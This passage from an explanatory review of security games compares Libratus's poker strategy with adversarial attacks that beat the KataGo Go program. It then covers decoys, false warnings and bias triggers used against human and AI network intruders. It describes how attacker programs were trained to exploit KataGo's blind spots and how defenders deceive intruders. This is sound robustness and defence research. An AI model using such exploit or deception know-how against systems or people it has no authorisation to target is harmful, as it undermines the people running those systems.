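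A two-target game in which the attacker values A and B almost equally fits these conditions if both sides choose at the same time and neither knows the other's exact payoffs. The theorem does not apply directly to a defender who announces its coverages and sticks to them, because the attacker then has nothing to predict, and the defender can make the attacker's choice predictable by avoiding coverages that make the two targets equally attractive. A defender who keeps revising the patrols in secret loses that advantage.

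The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. People who follow QR choose at random even when one target is better, so a defender can learn their probabilities without anyone having to be exactly indifferent between targets. Even when rational players can't predict each other's next move, Foster and Young note that their average behaviour may look regular to an observer and settle close to an equilibrium. A ranger might therefore learn what share of snares poachers set in each valley over a year and still not know where they will set them next week.

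## Can people beat game-playing programs that do not model them?

A defender that works out its strategy from the rules of the game, without fitting a model to past attacks, can't be misled by false ones. People searched hard for weaknesses in two programs, one for poker and one for Go, that ignored their human opponents' habits. The poker program won, but an amateur learned to beat the Go program more than nine times out of ten, even though it was much stronger than any human player.

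### How Libratus played

In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Players in no-limit poker can bet any amount up to all their chips, which gives the game about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to solve. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that Libratus first solved a smaller game that allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. The paper calls this solution the *blueprint*.

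Libratus computed the blueprint by playing against itself, using a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*. In each simulated hand, it also calculated how much more other actions would have earned (their "regret"), and it then chose high-regret actions more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret limits how much an opponent can exploit a strategy.

A zero-sum security game shows why. Suppose a defender and an attacker play many rounds, and the defender's average payoff is *m*. If the attacker's average regret is $\varepsilon_a$, no single target would have gained the attacker more than $\varepsilon_a$ extra per round. The defender's average coverages $\bar c$ therefore guarantee at least $m-\varepsilon_a$ wherever the attack falls. If the defender's average regret is $\varepsilon_d$, no fixed defence would have earned more than $m+\varepsilon_d$. The maximin strategy would have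 earned at least its value *v*, so *m* is at least $v-\varepsilon_d$. Together, these give

$$v - \min_i u^d(\bar c,i)\ \le\ \varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_d$$

The left side is the exploitability of the average coverages. This exploitability approaches zero as both regrets approach zero. In poker, this kind of guarantee applies only to the smaller game that the program solved.

For the later betting rounds, Libratus replaced its precomputed strategy, the blueprint, with a more detailed one calculated during play. Earlier programs had done this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. That assumption is an opponent model, even though it uses no data, and an opponent can exploit it by playing differently. Libratus instead solved a game in which the opponent, whatever their hand, can either play on or take the amount the blueprint predicts the hand is worth. The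 solution has to make playing on unattractive for every hand, so it needs no assumption about how the opponent played earlier.

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on three smaller poker games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand.

| Method for the last betting round | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
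|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the blueprint | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Assume the opponent followed the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Make no such assumption | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The assumption gave the best result in one game but made exploitability almost ten times worse in another. The safe method cut exploitability by at least three quarters in all three games.

Libratus used the same approach when an opponent made a bet of a size that was missing from its model. The older method was to round the bet to the nearest size in the model, but the best reply to a bet of $150 may be quite different from the best reply to $100 or $200. In a small test game with one of three bet sizes missing from the model, exploitability was 1,465 with rounding and 119 with safe solving.

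### Finding holes and repairing them

According to IBTimes UK's *Humanity folds*, the professionals said they would share strategies every night to find a weakness. The prize money gave them little reason to do so, because each was guaranteed $20,000 and the other $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. A good tip to a colleague could therefore cost a player money.

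Unusual bets in the first two rounds were an obvious place to look for weaknesses, because Libratus still rounded those bets to the nearest size in its blueprint. Every night, the program reviewed the opening-round bets that the four players had used most that day, giving priority to those furthest from any size in the blueprint. It then computed equilibrium replies and added the ones that were ready by morning. Sandholm says in HPCwire's *Carnegie Mellon AI Beats Top Poker Pros* that the program fixed the top three weaknesses each night.

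These repairs used opponents' behaviour to decide which part of the game to solve next, but mostly did not predict what opponents would do. Brown and Sandholm avoided exploiting opponents' habits because doing so would have made Libratus exploitable too. A player who made odd bets to mislead the program might have wasted a night of its computing time, but could not have trained it to expect the wrong hands. One kind of repair did assume that the opponent would keep using the new bet size, and Libratus used it only against players who did so most of the time.

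By the sixth day, the humans were within $50,000 of the lead, according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). They finished $1,766,250 behind in chips, a loss of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Folding every hand would have lost 750 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm's significance test implies a margin of error of about 80 thousandths either way, so the final result was not luck. But luck could easily have moved the score by half a million dollars over the first six days, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the professionals had found a serious weakness in the program.

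The match also doesn't show how much the overnight repairs helped, since nobody played against a version without them. There is better evidence that the real-time calculations helped. Against the previous best poker program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. The version with real-time calculations won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

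The win also does not prove that Libratus had low exploitability in the full game. Its four opponents had 20 days and no copy of the program, so they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies. By contrast, the researchers who attacked the Go program had a copy and could practise against it as much as they liked.

### The flaw in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, released in 2019, learned by playing against itself and was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

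Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its first method was to get KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. This won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, but giving KataGo a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

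Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against the repaired version and found a deeper flaw. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

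The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attacker's method from its game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

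KataGo did not model human players, but it did model its opponent. Its search uses its own network to predict the other side's replies, so it assumes an opponent who plays like KataGo. An attacker who makes the right kind of bad moves does not fit that assumption. Searching further helps because it covers more of the replies that the network rated unlikely, which may be why the attacker's win rate fell as the number of visits rose.

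### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo was trained to beat copies of itself, which rarely built large rings of stones. A comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* estimates that such positions appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a per cent of its training games, too few for the network to learn a general way of judging them. Johanson and Bowling's poker records of Orange playing itself also had too few examples of some situations.

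A flaw like this hardly affects average results, but an opponent who knows about it can exploit it in every game. If one opponent in 10,000 uses a strategy that beats the program 97 per cent of the time, fixing the flaw completely would raise the program's overall win rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Libratus also learned from self-play, so self-play alone does not explain the difference. Its method tracks regret for actions it didn't take, including those a strong player would seldom choose, which limits exploitability within the smaller game. Wang and colleagues note that some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo's training concentrates on promising moves and gives no such guarantee in practice.

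### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

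In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more training, along with two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the flaw by judging groups of stones too locally. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each repair.

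| Repair | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
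| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched further. The version trained for nine rounds rarely lost to any of the earlier attackers in the series. But it was weak against new attackers, even when they differed so little that a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, points out that there are an enormous number of different ring positions. A ring can vary in size, for example.

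Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, using methods that look for an equilibrium, or letting the program update itself while an attacker is still learning. The last idea resembles Libratus's overnight repairs.

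The published evidence since then is much thinner. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He avoided fights and built up secure territory, which is ordinary good play for someone who starts ahead. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that a month later, the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. This was a remark on a livestream, not a test. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

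### What carries over to security games

In a basic security game, the planner can find any flaw like KataGo's by calculating the defender's payoff at each target and identifying the worst case. But the result depends on how accurate the list of targets and payoffs is. The planner has to supply both, whereas the rules of poker fix what a player can do and what each hand is worth.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game splits the guard evenly between A and B, which guarantees −1/2 if the planner's model is right. If the defender actually loses 2 instead of 1 when an attack on B succeeds, an attack on B gives the defender −1 on average. With the right figures, the defender would cover A a third of the time and B two thirds, which guarantees −2/3. Now suppose the planner has instead overlooked a third target, where the defender also loses 1 if an attack succeeds. An attack there always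 succeeds, so the defender again gets −1, but covering each target a third of the time would have guaranteed −2/3. In both cases the planner calculates an exploitability of zero, but it is really 1/3.

A defender could repair its plan the way Libratus did. After an attack on an overlooked target, the planner would add that target to the game and solve it again, without guessing how often attackers will return. False attacks would do limited harm, because the new plan would guard against attacks on every listed target. However, the defender may discover a gap only after serious harm. Libratus lost some chips when a professional found an unusual bet, but an airport might learn of a missing target from a successful bombing. Some gaps are also harder to notice than a new bet size, such as a fish vendor's new way of hiding sales, and inspectors can't add what they don't notice to their model.

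Larger security games, with patrols moving over time, may have too many strategies for a planner to check them all. The planner can instead train a neural network by self-play, but good results against past attackers are weak evidence of how it would do in the worst case. A better test is to train a new attacker against the finished defence, as Tseng and colleagues did. A successful attack sets a lower bound on the defence's exploitability, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker needed more training.

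Many defenders would also profit less from ignoring their opponents than Libratus's large win suggests. Poker players make mistakes that lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. But a defender who plays maximin in the two-target game gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes, and in Yang and colleagues' contests with paid players, maximin lost to quantal response.

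## Do models of human attackers work in computer networks?

The defender of a computer network controls much of what an intruder sees, unlike a ranger, who can move patrols around a forest but can't change what it looks like. The network defender can therefore cause an intruder's mistakes as well as predict them. Some defenders add *decoys*, which are fake machines or files that look real. Others disguise a machine's features, for example by making it look out of date, or display false warnings that somebody is watching. Researchers call these methods *cyber deception*.

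### Warnings that may be bluffs

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested bluffing in a game about employees who hack their own company. Players see six computers, and security analysts monitor two of them at any time. The screen shows each computer's coverage, reward and penalty. After the player picks a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is monitoring it. The player then either attacks or withdraws for zero points.

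A monitored computer always produces a warning. An unmonitored one produces a false warning with probability

$$b_i = \frac{c_i\,|p_i^a|}{(1-c_i)\,r_i^a}$$

This makes an attack after a warning worth zero on average. For example, one computer had a coverage of 0.36, a reward of 5 and a penalty of −5. The formula gives a bluffing probability of 0.56, so a warning appears 72 per cent of the time and half of the warnings are false. A player who attacks anyway is equally likely to win or lose 5 points.

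The theory assumes that a perfectly rational attacker withdraws after every warning, even though attacking would be no worse. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium also assumes that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. Warnings appear in two thirds of trials on average, so this attacker would attack in only a third.

The players were Mechanical Turk workers, who each made 100 choices over four rounds with different payoffs. They earned a dollar plus a capped bonus of two cents a point. One group of 98 faced the bluffing scheme. A second group of 96 faced it too but also learned how often each computer's warnings were false. A third group of 96 never saw a warning.

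Players attacked in 98 per cent of trials without warnings, 79 per cent with bluffing, and 81 per cent with bluffing when they also knew the bluffing rate. After a warning, they attacked a little over 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the warning was true. Bluffing reduced attacks, but by much less than the theory predicted.

The tie explains a large part of the shortfall. A quantal response (QR) attacker, who splits ties evenly, would attack after half of the warnings and so in about 67 per cent of all trials. People attacked more often than this, so they seem to have favoured attacking. But ignoring the warnings did not lower their payoff on average, and total scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

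Cranford and colleagues conclude from the second group that people ignored the bluffing rate or did not know how to use it. A simpler possibility is that attacking after a warning was a fair bet, so knowing the percentages gave players no strong reason to change their behaviour. A better test would make players lose points on average if they attacked after a warning. If only 40 per cent of the warnings at the example computer were false, the average loss would be one point. The drawback is that warnings would then appear 60 per cent of the time instead of 72, so attackers would more often know that nobody was watching.

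### Predicting choices from remembered outcomes

Cranford and colleagues modelled their players with *instance-based learning*, a psychological model of memory like the one tested in the metro game. Its simulated attacker stores each past choice as an *instance*, which records the situation, the action and the points that followed. To judge a new attack, it averages the outcomes of earlier ones, giving more weight to those that are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. The weight depends on the instance's *activation*:

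$$A_i = \ln\Bigl(\sum_j t_j^{-d}\Bigr) + S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the *j*th occurrence of the instance, and *d* sets how quickly memories fade. $S_i$ is zero if the instance matches the present situation exactly and negative if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. If $x_i$ is the outcome stored in instance *i*, the expected result of attacking is

$$V = \sum_i P_i\,x_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_k e^{A_k}}$$

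The attacker goes ahead if *V* is above zero. The weights have the same form as in QR, but they apply to memories instead of targets.

Suppose an attacker has ignored two warnings, winning 5 points one turn ago and losing 5 points four turns ago. With no noise and *d* at its standard value of 1/2, the win has twice the weight of the loss, so *V* is about 1.7 and the attacker ignores the next warning too. If the win and loss had come in the opposite order, *V* would be about −1.7 and the attacker would withdraw, even though the true odds are the same.

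The simulated attacker also stores its earlier expectations as memories. If it attacks and loses 5 points, *V* falls to about −1.7 when only outcomes are stored, but to −0.6 when the earlier expectation of 1.7 is stored too, so it takes less good luck to make the attacker try again. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to what one already believes.

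Cranford and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated attackers through each version of the game. With bluffing, the predicted share of players attacking in each trial was typically within about four percentage points of the real share. The model also reproduced the range of behaviour, from players who usually withdrew to those who almost always attacked. This is impressive for a model that mostly uses standard settings, but it was not a pure prediction, because they had revised an earlier version to match people better. The earlier version, which did not store expectations, attacked after only about half of the warnings. The revised model was also typically off by 13 percentage points for players who knew the bluffing rate, unless it ignored that rate.

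Instance-based learning predicts different choices for two attackers who have had different luck, unlike subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) with fixed weights. A defender could use this to tailor warnings to each intruder, as Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues aim to do in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*. Their early versions did slightly better than schemes that assume perfect rationality. But on a real network, the defender would have to know which attempts came from the same person and what that person had experienced elsewhere.

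### Professional attackers and decoys

The Tularosa Study used a much more realistic task. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed its records of 123 *red-teamers*, professionals who look for weaknesses in organisations' systems by attacking them with permission. Each participant spent a day attacking their own copy of a network with 50 real machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but could not be broken into. In both the decoy and no-decoy groups, some participants read that there might be deception on the network.

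| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported (average) | Alerts for one common exploit against real machines (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told of deception | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told of deception | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told of deception | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told of deception | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful exploits, or attacks that use a weakness in a system. They also sent commands to fewer real machines, an average of 23 compared with 32. All of them set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit against a real machine, so a defender watching those alarms would have had some warning.

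When decoys were present, 52 per cent of the commands that contained a machine's address targeted a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is roughly what we would expect if attackers could not tell them apart. Much of the benefit can therefore be explained without a special theory of human judgement, because decoys double the number of places to search and an intruder who searches widely is likely to touch one.

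The overall result is more convincing than any single measure because many different measures pointed the same way. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left out most of those that were not significant, so some of the borderline findings may be due to chance. The participants also had only a day and faced no penalty for being caught. In another controlled experiment, Shade, Rogers and colleagues' *The Moonraker Study*, deception on the machines themselves stopped participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

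### Trying to trigger attackers' biases

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, wants to go further and exploit biases in intruders' thinking. IARPA's *ReSCIND* describes a programme that began in 2023, is due to last 45 months and has included more than 20 studies with human subjects. The programme's researchers look for signs of these biases in intruders' behaviour and design *triggers*, network features meant to bring the biases out.

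*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 61 skilled participants spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated small-business network. The network had 38 machines, 13 of them on the only complete route to its most valuable data. For 41 participants, it also contained triggers meant to exploit biases in their judgement. One was a note, apparently from an earlier intruder, that offered a quick but risky shortcut. It targeted *loss aversion*, the extra weight that people give to losses. Another used account names that suggested powers the accounts did not have. It targeted *base rate neglect*, the tendency to judge by appearances and forget how likely something was to begin with.

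In the second experiment, participants who faced triggers directed 49.5 per cent of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 67.8 per cent for the control group. They also set off more alarms on one machine. Across all the groups, participants with triggers did not get as far into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants did not get past the second of twelve stages. The misleading account names had no clear effect on how people used administrator accounts or how quickly they tried to gain more privileges.

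It's also hard to say how much of the diversion came from bias. The control group saw no triggers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a psychological trigger from that of an ordinary distraction. Even a perfectly rational intruder might investigate a note that seems to contain useful login details.

Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, examined 33 participants from the same experiments and found no significant effect of the triggers on their use of attack techniques (p = 0.189). However, they tested only whether the triggers changed the total number of times people used these techniques, so they could have missed a switch from one technique to another.

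The participants' scores on four psychological tests predicted which techniques they used. For example, people who scored higher for reflective thinking moved between machines more and searched for information less. But the counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumed, so its p-values are too small. After a rough correction, dividing each test statistic by 3.6, only two of the four psychological tests remain significant predictors.

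Another ReSCIND team ran hacking contests that attracted 327 people in all, according to SRI's *ASCEND*. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) reports on two of the challenges, held at events in Bangkok and Turin. The triggers were meant to make people give too much weight to whatever was mentioned repeatedly. In one challenge, half the entries in a server log named a web page that wasn't vulnerable, and a tenth named the page that was. The control group saw no log.

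The trigger had a significant effect in only one of the two challenges. Participants who met it spent about 31 seconds on pages with no weakness, and the others spent 9.5 seconds. The extra 21 seconds is small in a contest of about two hours. Repeated mentions in a log are also a reasonable clue, so following them is not necessarily a mistake.

*Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (2026) found a stronger effect. Expert red-teamers were fooled by a server that showed signs of a weakness that was extremely unlikely in that setting, and their performance dropped significantly. Beltz and colleagues' trigger for base rate neglect had no clear effect on the behaviour they measured, so the details of a lure may matter as much as the bias it exploits.

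Charles River Analytics' *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense* reports that five further studies with expert attackers all found some effect. This is a contractor's account of its own work and gives no figures, so it adds little evidence. Rich (2025), in *Cyberpsychology*, reviewed the wider literature and found that the field lacked empirical validation, had no standard measures of success and had produced few practical systems.

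### Attackers who expect deception

The Tularosa participants who knew there might be deception did no better against the decoys than those who didn't know. They touched a decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21, perhaps because they were looking for them. Only one person in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that decoys may work even better when attackers know about them. The evidence for this is weaker, since the two groups with decoys reported nearly the same number of successful exploits. Eleven informed participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 uninformed participants. The informed participants may have made less progress, as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think, or some of them may have learned to leave suspicious machines alone.

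Telling people about deception when there were no decoys had no statistically significant effect. Some participants still blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist, and they reported fewer successful exploits on average. Each group had about 30 people, and their results varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Game-theoretic results are less encouraging. Nguyen and Xu (2022), in *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?*, studied defenders who give a false impression of how heavily they patrol each target. They proved that this deception becomes less effective as attackers respond in more sophisticated ways. It leaves the defender worse off against the most sophisticated attacker they considered.

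The two-target game suggests how this can happen. Suppose the defender displays coverage of 0.76 on A and 0.24 on B but always keeps the guard at B. An attacker who believes the display goes to B and fails. One who realizes it is false goes to A and succeeds, and the defender loses 1. If attackers ignore the display, the game is again the one where both sides move at once, and the defender gets −1/2 instead of −1/4. A defender known for faking its coverage can no longer benefit from announcing it honestly.

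The red-teamers could not respond so cleverly because they knew only that there *might* be deception, not what share of the machines were decoys or how a decoy behaved. An intruder who has spent months on similar networks, or has bought the same decoy software, would know more. Hitaj and colleagues warn that intruders can change their strategy quickly once they are aware of a deceptive defence. Testing the same red-teamers again after explaining the decoys or triggers to them would show how much of the effect remains.

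### Changing route during an attack

Intruders also learn during an attack, because a failed attempt may be a reason to try another way in. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models intruders who adapt in this way. In the model, a network is a set of routes to a target, and each step on a route has a *control*, such as a firewall or a login. An attempt on a control takes time and has a known probability of success, which never rises after a failure. After a fixed number of failures, the control locks permanently.

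An intruder who reaches the target after a total time *T* gets a payoff of $e^{-\rho T}$, where ρ measures how much speed matters. An intruder who never reaches it gets nothing. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls to minimize the payoff from the best possible attack.

The intruder can switch routes after any attempt, so the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the network. Tan and colleagues proved that the best plan is still simply to try, at each point, the available control with the highest *index*, a number calculated for each control. This index extends the *Gittins index*, a classic solution to the multi-armed bandit problem. The proof covers networks built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. For these networks, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

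One of their examples shows why switching matters. With ρ = 1, an intruder is certain to get past control A in 2.5 units of time, so attacking A is worth $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.082. The intruder is also certain to get past control B, in 1 unit, but B leads only to further controls. Each takes 0.1 units, allows one attempt and has a 10 per cent chance of success. With only one or two controls behind B, the intruder should choose A. With three or more, B is better, because the intruder gets past it once and can then try each of the others in turn. With 20, attacking through B is worth about 0.177.

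A defender who treats these as 20 separate routes, each with its own copy of B, would conclude that A is still the best choice and would then estimate the attack's value at less than half the true figure.

The intruder in this model is perfectly rational and knows every probability, but human attackers may persist longer when an attack fails. In the Tularosa Study, participants who faced decoys without being told about deception received nearly three times as many failure messages from one common exploit as any other group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants blamed themselves or their tools and kept trying.

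A defence against the perfect intruder also limits what a stubborn one can achieve, as long as the map of the network and the probabilities are right, though the defence may use up delay on routes that people would rarely take. The opposite mistake is to plan for intruders who follow rules of thumb. Tan and colleagues point to earlier work on a simpler version of the game, in which this could produce very poor defences.

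### When the attacker is an AI agent

AI agents can now attack networks, and a model fitted to people may not describe how these agents choose. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) compares people with programs, though as defenders rather than attackers. Online workers protected a synthetic network of six nodes for 40 rounds. They tended to repeat a choice after a success and avoid it after a failure, as players did in the poaching game, but the automated defenders did not. This is a reason to test AI attackers separately instead of assuming that they respond to success and failure as people do.

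Instance-based learning is the model least likely to carry over unchanged to AI attackers, because its rate of forgetting describes human memory and an AI agent can keep a complete record of what it has tried. It is also uncertain whether bias triggers would work on AI agents. Charles River Analytics suggests that AI systems have their own biases, which defenders could learn to exploit, but the five studies it describes tested people. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) argues that AI agents give researchers a reason to build new game models that drop the usual assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs. This argument is a research proposal and doesn't show how such agents attack.

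Decoys depend less on psychology, since any intruder that can't tell a fake machine from a real one will waste some effort and may set off an alarm. The wasted effort may matter less to a program that can easily make many attempts, but the alarm is just as useful. Neither Tan and colleagues' defence nor Rahman and colleagues' argument for planning around small random errors depends on the attacker being human.

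Defenders may also find it easier to collect data on AI agents than on people. They could run a publicly available agent against their own network thousands of times and vary the defence between runs, which no park can do with poachers. The results would apply only to that agent with those instructions, and an attacker could switch to another agent. Attackers who obtain a copy of the defence could also practise against it, as researchers did with KataGo.
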